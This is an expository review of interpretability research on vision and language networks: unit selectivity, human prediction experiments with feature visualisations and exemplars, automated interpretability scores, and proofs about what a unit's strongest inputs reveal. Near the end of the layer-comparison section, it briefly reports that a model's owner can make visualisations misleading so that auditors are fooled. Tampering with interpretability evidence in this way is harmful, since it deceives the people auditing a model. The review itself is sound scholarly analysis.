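Selectivity might affect robustness as well as accuracy on clean photographs. In a follow-up that Meta AI summarises, Leavitt and Morcos found that networks with less selective units were more robust to blur and noise but easier to fool with adversarial examples. They suggest that units contribute more consistently when selectivity is low, which gives an attacker more to exploit. So the best level of selectivity may depend on what can go wrong with the input.

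Other methods of making units more selective have had benefits too. In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) added a gate that assigns each channel to one or a few classes and lets its activation pass only for images of those classes. They report that their networks located objects and detected adversarial examples better than conventionally trained ones. Both results favour selective units, although detecting an attack is different from withstanding it.

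*Beyond Interpretability* (2024) trained a classifier on features from a fixed network after making 90% of the training labels noisy. The classifier was most accurate on boathouses, for which it relied most on a feature whose top images were all boathouses. It was least accurate on jeans, for which it relied most on a feature whose top images came from several classes. This comparison covers only the best and worst classes, and boathouses may simply be easier to recognise than jeans.

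### Selective neurons in language models

Language-model researchers have had a similar argument about monosemantic neurons, which respond to only one thing. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) proposed that large models perform well partly because they have fewer such neurons, and that suppressing them would improve smaller models. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, tried this while training Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They penalised the 2% of neurons that scored as most monosemantic in two middle layers. Average scores on three question-answering tests rose by roughly one percentage point, a relative gain of about 2%.

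This evidence is weak. The models had only a tenth of their normal training, and on one of the three tests every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The measure of monosemanticity is also doubtful. It squares the difference between a neuron's activation and its average activation, then divides by the variance, so a neuron that fires rarely but strongly for two unrelated things would also score high.

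Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, dispute this premise, having found no consistent relation between a model's size and how monosemantic its neurons were. They also found that training models on people's preferences between answers made neurons in the earlier layers more monosemantic, and they argue for encouraging monosemanticity. But they too relied on indirect measures, such as how much a model's activations differ from one text to another. A survey of the field, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), calls the question unsettled.

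A more recent experiment suggests that selectivity needn't reduce performance if a network has enough units. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on simple children's stories. Their main model has 8,192 neurons in each of five layers, but at every step a gate sets all except the eight most active in each layer to zero. To measure how interpretable the neurons were, they had GPT-4o-mini describe each one from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to sort 20 new texts into those that activated the neuron and those that did not. GPT-4o-mini was right 86.6% of the time for this model's neurons and 60.5% of the time for those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, where guessing would give 50%.

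The gated model needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary one. An ordinary model with the same 8,192 neurons per layer reached only 66.7%, so most of the improvement came from the gate. Leavitt and Morcos had kept the size of their networks fixed and rewarded selectivity for classes, whereas the gate lets each neuron learn what to respond to during training. Either difference could explain why selectivity harmed performance so much less here.

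The sparse model also depends on its selective neurons. For each of 15 prompts, Korznikov and colleagues looked for the smallest group of neurons that could reproduce the model's prediction with all the others set to zero. For 14 of the prompts, a group of 50 or fewer preserved at least 95% of the predicted word's probability, and the median group had 12.

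## Do feature visualisations help people predict what a unit will do?

A feature visualisation is meant to help people understand a unit. One way to test whether it does is to show people the visualisation and ask them to predict how the unit will respond to images they haven't seen. This is a stricter test than asking whether the visualisation looks meaningful, but people don't have to put the feature into words. Someone who recognised only a shared texture, which didn't count in Gale and colleagues' test, could still predict correctly.

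### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, were the first to test such predictions for units in a network's hidden layers. They used GoogLeNet and treated each channel as one unit. A trial goes like this:

1. On one side of the screen, the participant sees nine reference images that activate the unit strongly. On the other side are nine that activate it as little as possible. In some trials these are synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' recipe, and in others they are real photographs from ImageNet.
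2. Two new photographs appear in the centre. One activates the unit strongly, and the other is among the photographs that activate it least.
3. The participant picks the photograph that they expect to activate the unit strongly, by clicking on a number from 1 to 3 that also records how confident they are.
4. The screen shows the right answer, and the next trial begins with a different unit.

The researchers told participants without a background in the field that the strongly activating images were a computer program's "favorite images", and asked which of the two new photographs would be another favourite. They took both photographs from the extreme ends of the unit's activation range to measure the most that the reference images could help.

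In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units. Without any reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. It rose to 82% with synthetic images and 92% with exemplars, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Participants were also more confident with exemplars, and about 3.7 seconds faster on the trials they got right.

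The difference between 82% and 92% accuracy is larger than it looks, because guessing alone gives 50%. If participants know the answer in some trials and guess in the rest, 82% accuracy means they know it in 64% of trials, and 92% means they know it in 84%.

A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, found an even larger difference. With the same display, accuracy was 72% with synthetic images and 91% with exemplars. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, which is how many publications present feature visualisations, accuracy was 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with an exemplar. Adding more images, or images that activate the unit weakly, improved accuracy with both kinds but helped more with exemplars.

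Neither expertise nor careful selection of units made a significant difference to accuracy. In the second experiment, ten experts did no better than 13 lay people. In the first, nine of the units were hand-picked for being easy to interpret, mostly from Olah and colleagues' selection, and participants were only slightly more accurate on these than on random units. This offers some reassurance to readers who suspect that published pictures show only the best cases, but with so few participants and hand-picked units, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage.

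The two test photographs came from the same dataset as the exemplars, which may seem unfair to synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues defend testing on natural images because people mostly want to explain how units behave on them. That is a good answer if the goal is to predict responses to photographs, but it doesn't settle whether synthetic images are better at showing *why* a unit responds.

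### Hiding part of the photograph

Olah and colleagues' main argument for synthetic images was that, unlike exemplars, they should leave out whatever merely appears alongside the cause of a unit's response. Asking participants to choose between two photographs does not test this advantage. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, a participant who wrongly thinks it detects whole faces will still correctly pick the photograph of a dog.

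Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, based their task on the idea that someone who knows what causes an effect can predict what happens when the cause is removed. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet unit and covered part of it with a plain square, 90 pixels wide, which hides about 16% of the image. They tried the square in every position and kept two copies of the photograph, one with the square where it lowered the activation most and one with the square where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more strongly. If the unit responds to dogs' heads, for example, the right answer is the copy in which the head is still visible.

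The experiment involved 323 crowdworkers, and the analysis covered 50 people in each of five conditions. One group saw nine synthetic images as references, another saw nine exemplars, and a third saw five exemplars and four synthetic images. A fourth saw exemplars blurred everywhere except in the region that most affected the unit's activation, and the last saw no reference images.

People without references were right about 60% of the time, and those with any kind of reference were right 66% to 68% of the time. This improvement was statistically significant, but the differences between the kinds of reference were not. People shown exemplars did no worse than those shown other references, as they should have if exemplars mislead people about causes.

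The 60% shows that people can do fairly well at this task without knowing anything about the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues tried several rules of thumb that ignore the reference images, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden, and the best of them reached 63%. So the reference images added only a few points to what people could score by looking for the main object.

This is good evidence against a large causal advantage for synthetic images, but the task may not be sensitive enough to detect a small one. The blurred exemplars showed directly which region mattered, yet they helped no more than the other references. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, were only 1 to 6 points more accurate at it than the crowdworkers. Something other than the choice of references must have limited accuracy.

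One likely cause is the square, which can easily cover a dog's eyes and the rest of its face together. The task then can't distinguish an eye detector from a face detector, which is the kind of confusion that synthetic images were supposed to clear up. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed-size square limits how precisely they can hide a feature. Some pairs of copies also differed little in how strongly they activated the unit, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger.

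### Are newer networks easier to interpret?

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, and there were reasons to hope that newer networks would be easier to understand. Models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, so they may rely on features that people recognise. Larger models have more units, so each unit may have to represent fewer features.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), tested this by asking people to choose between two photographs. They compared nine models with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, and others on 400 million images collected from the web. They tested 767 units and collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 crowdworkers. Of those responses, 76,000 passed their checks for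 attention and understanding.

With exemplars, people predicted correctly about 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and neither more parameters nor more training data helped. The models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% but was unrelated to how well people could predict their units from exemplars. The researchers planned the study to detect differences of ten percentage points, the smallest they thought would matter in practice, so their result is stronger evidence against a large improvement than a small one.

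Exemplars were more helpful than synthetic images for all seven models on which the researchers tested both. They did not make synthetic images for the two vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches and compares them, because there was no generally accepted way to do it. Synthetic images worked better for a network trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version of the same network, as one would expect if the patterns that fool classifiers also degrade synthetic images. Exemplars were still far more helpful for the network trained to resist adversarial examples.

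The 80% depends heavily on the choice of test photographs. In two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most extreme photographs with slightly less extreme ones, such as a photograph that activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the others. Accuracy with exemplars fell sharply, and kept falling as the photographs became less extreme. In the one model where they also made the task harder for synthetic images, accuracy with those images fell almost to chance. The units that people predicted best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they could still predict well in the harder versions. The 80% therefore measures how well people can tell a unit's strongest inputs from its weakest, and is little evidence of how well they understand its responses in between.

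### Replacing the participants with an algorithm

Experiments with people are expensive. The nine-model study cost about $12,000 in payments to crowdworkers and covered fewer than a hundred units in most of the models. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automated the task with DreamSim, an existing program that rates how similar two images look and is tuned to match people's judgements.

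Let E⁺ be a unit's strongly activating exemplars and E⁻ its weakly activating ones, and let q⁺ and q⁻ be the two test photographs. The algorithm calculates s(q, E), the average similarity between a test photograph and a set of exemplars, for all four combinations. It then calculates how much more each photograph resembles the strong exemplars than the weak ones:

Δ⁺ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

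The greater the difference Δ⁺ − Δ⁻, the easier it is to match the photographs to the right sets. For example, if the strongly activating photograph has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the two sets, and the weakly activating one has 0.35 and 0.4, then Δ⁺ is 0.3, Δ⁻ is −0.05 and Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ is 0.35. A standard S-shaped function turns the difference into a probability of choosing correctly, which is 0.5 when the difference is zero. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of this probability over 20 pairs of photographs. The researchers set the formula's single adjustable constant using 5% of the units that people had already judged.

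The score predicts human accuracy well. Its correlation with accuracy on individual units was 0.80, and the researchers estimated that random variation in people's answers would limit even a perfect score to about 0.82. For whole models, the correlation was at least 0.94. The researchers also tested the score on units nobody had judged before. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units, then gave them to 236 new participants. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

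Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest. Models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores (correlation between −0.5 and −0.6). The nine-model study had been too small to show this for exemplars. The best units had similar scores in every model. Most of the difference between models came from the worst units, because some models had a large group that scored not far above chance.

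Wider layers tended to score higher. This fits the theory of superposition, although wide layers may also differ from narrow ones in other ways. In a first test on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features, the features scored no better overall than the layer's own units.

The researchers also followed one ResNet-50 during training. Its average score rose to about 0.93 in the first epoch and then declined, while its accuracy kept improving. Ranadive and colleagues found a similar early peak in class selectivity. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network begins with simple features that are easy to recognise, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones. The network scored above chance even before training, apparently because many of its untrained units already responded to colour.

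### Answering by elimination

All this work assumes that people who choose the right photograph have understood what the unit responds to. But when Borowski and colleagues looked at individual trials, they were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image" and didn't know how people had done it.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. In one of its examples, the weakly activating exemplars all show corn, as does one of the two test photographs. The strongly activating exemplars have nothing obvious in common. A participant can conclude that the unit is not a corn detector and correctly choose the other photograph without knowing what the unit responds to.

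To measure how much the strong exemplars help, the researchers ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly each one activated the unit, then replaced the strong exemplars with images from around position 25,000. They left the weak exemplars unchanged. If people had been relying on the strong exemplars, their accuracy should have dropped to 50%.

| Network | Accuracy in 2023 | Accuracy with uninformative references | Difference |
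|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | about 26 points |

Both results in the control experiment, the first from 62 participants and the second from 46, were significantly above 50%. If each model is measured from its own baseline, ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, looks easier to interpret than ResNet-50, although ResNet-50 had looked slightly easier without that adjustment.

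The control shows that raw scores for different models aren't comparable, but it doesn't establish the new order, which depends on correcting for the baseline by subtraction. A model with a higher baseline has less room to improve, so another way to correct for it is to divide the improvement by the distance from the baseline to 100%. By that measure, ResNet-50 gets 23/40, or 57.5%, and ViT-B/32 gets 26.4/46.4, or 56.9%, so the two are practically equal. The original three-point difference was also well below the ten points treated as meaningful in the 2023 study.

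The automated score has the same weakness, as a rearrangement of its formula shows:

Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)]

The second bracket contains only the weak exemplars. If they all show corn and q⁻ does too, this bracket is large whatever the strong exemplars show, and the unit gets a good score. The close match between the score and people's answers doesn't rule this problem out, because people may also have been matching q⁻ to the weak exemplars. The ranking of 835 models could therefore partly reflect how uniform each model's weakest inputs are.

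Knowing what a unit doesn't respond to helps people predict its behaviour, but people want a label for what activates the unit, and ruling things out doesn't provide one.

This criticism doesn't undermine the finding that exemplars are more helpful than synthetic images. Elimination requires weakly activating references, and Borowski and colleagues also tested displays without them. Exemplars still did better, by 73% to 65% with a single image, and also with nine strongly activating images. The occlusion experiment isn't affected either, because it never showed weakly activating references and it measured its own baseline of 60%. But the criticism does mean that the 80% result shouldn't be compared with a baseline of 50%.

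Similar tasks are still in use. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (May 2026), participants see 24 images from one end of a unit's range and choose which of two other groups matches them. They have no second set of reference images to help them rule out the wrong group. The study also includes an untrained network as a baseline.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. They used features found with sparse autoencoders instead of single units, because single units are often polysemantic. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image made with a newer method called MACO, nine exemplar photographs, and heat maps showing where in each photograph the feature was active. Because everyone saw all three, we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped.

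In the first task, the participant sees a new photograph and clicks where they think the feature is active. The researchers compare the click with a heat map of that photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and let m be the share of pixels below the map's average value. The score is

0.5 × p/m if p is less than m, and

0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

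A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest pixel scores 1. If 70% of the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel hotter than 91% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.3 = 0.85.

Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as the chance level for every model, but random clicks average 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.40 in this example. The average is lower for features that are active in one small spot. This puts models with concentrated features at a slight disadvantage, but those models still did best.

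A bigger concern is that the researchers report no control with uninformative references for this task, although their own criticism relied on one. People who simply click on the main object, which was a fairly good guide in the occlusion experiment, may do well without understanding the feature.

In the second task, participants describe the feature in a short sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A model that compares text with images measures each description's plausibility, which is its similarity to the parts of the exemplars where the feature is most active. Descriptions of the wrong feature have an average plausibility of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

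The researchers analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people, covering 545 to 1,305 features in each of six vision transformers. Two were supervised, meaning they learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on very large collections of images for use in many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone.

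| Model | Training | Clicking (0 to 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

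All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on clicking, plausibility and agreement. The pattern held with a different method of making the heat maps, and with six other models used to score the descriptions. It is less clear that supervised features are easier to understand, because a network trained to name what a photograph shows may have more features that are active on the main object. People who click on that object, or name it, would then score well whether or not they understood the feature.

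People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the pictures. They were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on clicking and agreement. This matters because in everyday use, researchers often have only their feeling of having understood a picture to rely on.

The models whose features were active in small, well-defined regions had the highest scores. This property correlated with the clicking score at 0.91 and with plausibility at 0.99. This may be because a feature that covers a small region gives people something definite to look at. However, the nine-model study by Zimmermann and colleagues tested a similar idea on individual units and found no reliable relation between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people predicted it. Colin and colleagues compared averages for only six models, which also differ in many other ways.

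Colin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability and its interpretability are unrelated, because none of the correlations with performance on three visual tasks was significant. But with only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in either direction to be significant. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy were −0.48 for clicking and agreement and −0.60 for plausibility, almost the same as the 2024 figure across 835 models. Colin and colleagues used different tasks, learned features instead of units, and mostly newer models, so their results support the earlier finding that better models are not easier to interpret. Together, the results suggest that better models may be somewhat harder to interpret.

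## Does a unit's best input reveal how it treats ordinary inputs?

When Erhan and colleagues introduced feature visualisation in 2009, they hoped that a unit's best input would be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". This assumes that a unit responds to its best input much as it does to ordinary ones, only more strongly. Experiments with people test this assumption only indirectly, because people can fail to understand an accurate picture. Geirhos and colleagues tested it without people by measuring what happens inside a network when it processes a synthetic image. They also worked out mathematically what a unit's extreme responses can reveal about its other responses.

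### Comparing activity layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues used an unmodified Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet. They visualised units in the output layer, where each unit stands for one class, so they knew what it should respond to. If a synthetic image for "cat" captures how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do, including any that respond to paws.

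The test works like this:

1. Pick ten ImageNet classes at random and generate ten visualisations for each. Collect photographs of the same classes, leaving out any that the network misclassifies.
2. Run two images through the network and record all the activations in one layer for each image.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the two lists. It is high if the parts of the layer that are most active for one image are also the most active for the other.
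4. Repeat this for many pairs of images in each of the network's 138 layers and sub-layers.

The raw correlations are hard to interpret, because some layers respond in a similar way to almost any image. Geirhos and colleagues therefore put them on a scale where 1 is the average similarity of two photographs of the same class and 0 is the average similarity of photographs of different classes:

score = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

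Here r_vis is the average correlation between a class's visualisations and its photographs, while r_same and r_diff are the average correlations between photographs of the same class and of different classes. If r_same is 0.40, r_diff is 0.20 and r_vis is 0.22, the score is (0.22 − 0.20)/(0.40 − 0.20), or 0.1.

In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the score was close to 0. The activity caused by a cat visualisation was only about as similar to the activity caused by cat photographs as the activity caused by photographs of flowers or pizza was. The score rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern. Some rise near the end is unavoidable, because the search keeps changing the image until the last layers strongly activate the "cat" output.

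Geirhos and colleagues go somewhat beyond their evidence when they conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. Low scores in the earliest layers wouldn't count against the method, since a cat can be drawn with many different edges and colours. Two photographs of cats may also share sofas and carpets, which a good visualisation should leave out, so even an ideal one might score well below 1. Neither point would explain away low scores in the middle layers, where Olah and colleagues had described units that respond to parts of objects. A picture that captures what makes something a cat should activate those units more than a picture of a pizza does. The more serious limitation is that the experiment covered only output units in one network, whereas researchers mostly use visualisations to label hidden units.

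A reviewer suggested that the visualisations might score badly only because they are unlike the photographs used in training, so Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two baselines using unfamiliar photographs. One set, ImageNet-V2, has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks are 10% to 15% less accurate on it. The other, NINCO, shows only things that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class still resembled each other far more than visualisations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. So the unfamiliarity of these photographs isn't enough to explain the result. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the visualisations could still differ from the training photographs much more than any other photograph does.

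*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the test with a different kind of synthetic image. The search started from a photograph instead of noise, and a penalty discouraged large changes to the network's internal activity. Ordinary visualisations again did badly, but the new images resembled photographs of their class more closely than those photographs resembled each other. This score is less impressive than it sounds, because the penalty directly rewards some of the similarity that the test measures. Without the penalty, the images drifted towards ordinary visualisations even when they started from a photograph. An unrestricted search for higher activation apparently tends to produce images that the network processes along different routes from photographs.

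A high score wouldn't prove that a visualisation is accurate. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If a unit responds only to the grass but its visualisation shows a realistic cow in a field, the visualisation would score highly and still mislead people about what the unit responds to.

A model's owner can also make visualisations misleading with almost no change in accuracy, so Geirhos and colleagues advise outside auditors not to rely on them.

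### What a perfect search would leave open

A better search might produce better images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore asked how much a researcher could learn from a perfect one.

Let x be an image, written as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the unit's activation, also between 0 and 1. A perfect search provides

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

that is, the images that activate the unit least and most, and the activation for each. This is more than researchers have in practice, because gradient ascent can stop at a lower peak and many publications show only the maximum. The task is to use these four things to predict f(x) for any other image.

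Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and compare two units:

f(x) = x¹⁰ and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰

Units f and g both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a perfect search for their best and worst inputs gives identical results. But at x = 0.5, f is about 0.001 and g is about 0.999. The first unit responds strongly only near its best input, with an activation above 0.5 only when x is above 0.93, while the second exceeds 0.5 whenever x is above 0.07. The average difference between them over the whole interval is 0.82, so the disagreement is not limited to a few points.

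Someone who knows only the extremes can do no better at x = 0.5 than predict 0.5, which is wrong by 0.499 for either unit. The theory generalises this. Let D be any rule that takes the four things in Φ(f) and returns a prediction for every image, and let ‖f − D(Φ(f))‖ be the largest error among those predictions.

Proposition 1 describes what is always possible. There is a rule D such that, for every function f,

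‖f − D(Φ(f))‖ ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

The rule is to predict the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum every time. It requires no understanding of the unit, and it can't be wrong by more than half the range.

Theorem 1 says that no rule can guarantee anything better, even if the researcher knows that the unit belongs to one of several restricted classes of function. For every rule D and every function f in such a class, the class contains another function f′ with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

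‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

The proof uses a pair of functions much like x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰. One stays at its minimum until halfway between x_min and x_max and then rises in a straight line to its maximum. The other rises in a straight line to its maximum by the halfway point and then stays there. At that point, the two functions differ by the full range. The rule receives the same information about both, so it must predict the same value for both, and that value must be wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

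Theorem 2 concerns the easier task of predicting only whether a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Let m = (f_min + f_max)/2 be the midpoint. For every rule D and every non-constant f in these classes, there is again a function f′ with the same extremes, and an image x for which f′(x) and the rule's prediction fall on different sides of m. The same kind of pair proves this, because at the halfway point one function is at its minimum and the other is at its maximum.

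### How much would a researcher need to know?

Geirhos and colleagues examined ten classes of function, from functions with no restrictions to those that always give the same response. An affine function is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and a piecewise affine function joins several of these. A monotonic function either never falls or never rises as its inputs increase. A convex function never goes above the straight line connecting two of its points, anywhere between those points.

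| What the researcher knows about the unit | Can they predict f(x) exactly? | Approximately? | Can they tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | no | no |
| it is a neural network | no | no | no |
| it is a neural network trained to minimise its error | no | no | no |
| its steepness has a known limit | no | no | only if the limit is low |
| it is piecewise affine | no | no | no |
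| it is monotonic | no | no | no |
| it is convex | no | no | no |
| it is affine, with two or more inputs | no | no | no |
| it is affine, with one input | yes | yes | yes |
| it is constant | yes | yes | yes |

"No" means that no rule works for every function in the class, although one may work for some of them. Knowing that the function is a neural network doesn't help, because a large enough network can reproduce any piecewise affine function exactly, including both functions in the proof. Knowing that the network was trained doesn't help either, because each of the two functions is the ideal solution for some set of training data.

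Limiting how steeply a unit's response can change helps its best input reveal how it treats ordinary inputs, if the limit is low enough to rule out the pair in the proof, in which each function covers its full range in half the distance. Suppose a unit has its minimum of 0 at x = 0 and its maximum of 1 at x = 1, and its slope can't exceed 1.2. Then f(0.3) can't be more than 0.36, so the response there must be closer to the minimum than to the maximum. A limit of 2 or more would allow the proof's pair. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples tend to be less steep, which may be one reason people found synthetic images more useful for such a network than for its ordinary counterpart.

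Knowing that a function is convex also helps a little. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the functions x and x¹⁰ are both convex and have the same extremes, but at x = 0.5 they equal 0.5 and 0.001. Predicting 0.25 there limits the error to about a quarter of the range instead of half. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee an error below a quarter for convex functions. Researchers still can't always tell which extreme is closer. At x = 0.9, the first function equals 0.9, but the second equals 0.35, which is closer to the minimum.

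The most surprising row is the one for affine functions with more than one input, because these are about as simple as a unit can be. Consider a unit that computes 0.9x + 0.1y and another that computes 0.1x + 0.9y, where x and y are two pixels with values between 0 and 1. Both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 1). At (1, 0), the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. (The proof in the paper treats every affine function with its minimum at (0, 0) as fully recoverable, which this pair contradicts. The theorem itself still holds, because it relies on a different pair, with extremes at (0, 1) and (1, 0).)

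For any number of pixels, the best image for an affine unit sets each pixel with a positive weight to 1 and each pixel with a negative weight to 0. The image shows the sign of every weight but not its size, so a pixel that barely affects the response can look the same as one that dominates it.

This depends on how the search is restricted. Erhan and colleagues limit the image's overall magnitude, which makes the best image a scaled copy of the weights. With a magnitude of 1, the best inputs for the two units are about (0.99, 0.11) and (0.11, 0.99), which are easy to tell apart. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a restriction of this kind could make predictions reliable for affine functions, but it doesn't guarantee reliable predictions for deeper units.

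### Are trained units like the counterexamples?

The theorems rule out a guarantee that visualisations predict a unit's behaviour, but they don't show that visualisations usually mislead. They show that for every unit a rule predicts well, there is a function with the same extremes that the rule predicts badly, but not that training ever produces that function. They are also about the largest error on any possible image, and nearly all possible images are static that no one needs to make predictions about.

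Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are not contrived, because they are simple functions that a network could easily learn. They do not say how often networks learn such functions, because this would require a much better understanding of which functions training tends to produce.

Measurements on a trained network suggest that looking only at the inputs that activate a unit most misses much of what the unit does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then calculated how much of a channel's total effect came from the photographs that activated it most.

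On average, the top 100 photographs, or 0.2% of the total, accounted for 1.5% of the effect. The top tenth accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. So a photograph near the top of the ranking matters several times as much as an average one, but there are so few of these that most of a channel's effect comes from the other photographs. In the first layer the effect was spread almost evenly, with only 12% coming from the top tenth, compared with 39% in the last group of layers. These percentages add up the size of every change, whether it helped or harmed the network, so many tiny changes on weakly activating photographs may make those photographs look more important than they are.

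Oikarinen and Weng found that a unit's weaker responses often came from something other than weaker versions of its best input, so the best input can be a poor summary of the unit. One channel responded most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sledges, but its lower activations came from dog-like animals, which no picture of its best input would suggest. Another channel was more consistent, responding to different kinds of bird at different levels of activation. These two channels resemble the two sides of the theoretical argument, and nobody could tell which was which from their strongest activations alone.

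Geirhos and colleagues also looked for evidence that simpler units are easier to understand, as their theory suggests. They took 84 units from Inception-V1 for which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had measured how well people could predict responses. For each unit, they ran gradient ascent from 20 photographs that strongly activated it and measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps. The angle would be zero for an affine unit, because its gradient never changes direction.

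People found units with smaller angles at the start of the search somewhat easier to predict (the rank correlation between angle and human score was −0.36). This correlation weakened when the researchers included all 512 steps. A second measure of simplicity, how far the search strayed from a straight line, had almost no correlation with the human scores (0.02). Given these mixed results, Geirhos and colleagues seem right to describe the evidence as preliminary.

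### Why people can still predict above chance

People who see synthetic images predict units' responses better than chance, and Geirhos and colleagues explain why this is consistent with Theorem 2. A person's way of reading the images is one particular rule, and the theorem allows any rule to succeed on some units, provided the same rule would fail on other possible units with the same extremes. They add that people have no known way to tell in advance which kind of unit they are looking at.

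That settles the logical question but not the practical one. The participants judged units from real networks, many chosen at random, and were right more often than not. If people's usual way of reading a picture misled them about as many units as it helped them predict, their accuracy would have been near 50%. Training therefore seems to favour units that people can partly predict.

The task was also much easier than the theorem's because it covered only the two ends of each unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs, accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance in the model they tested. We would expect this if a best input reveals what lies at the end of a unit's range but little about the middle.

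The best input is sometimes enough to indicate what a unit or region responds to. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, the images built for a face-selective region of the modelled brain were face-like in every run. But the paper warns that such images go beyond anything in nature, and that using them to infer what a region "really encodes" risks mistaking quirks of the model for facts about the brain.

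### Would exemplars fill the gap?

Researchers seldom rely on a synthetic image alone. Olah and colleagues recommended combining visualisations with other methods, and articles often print exemplars beside the synthetic images. Exemplars avoid the problem that the layer-by-layer test exposed, because they are real photographs and the network necessarily processes them as it does other photographs.

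Exemplars don't solve the mathematical problem, because they come from the top of the range too. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two piecewise affine functions can share the same five or ten highest peaks and still behave very differently, even close to those peaks. Suppose a researcher compares x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ at the inputs 0.98 and 0.99 as well as at their shared maximum, 1. The first function gives 0.82 and 0.90, while the second gives almost exactly 1 for both. This is a useful hint that the first unit is more selective, but the researcher still has to guess how both units respond to inputs below 0.98.

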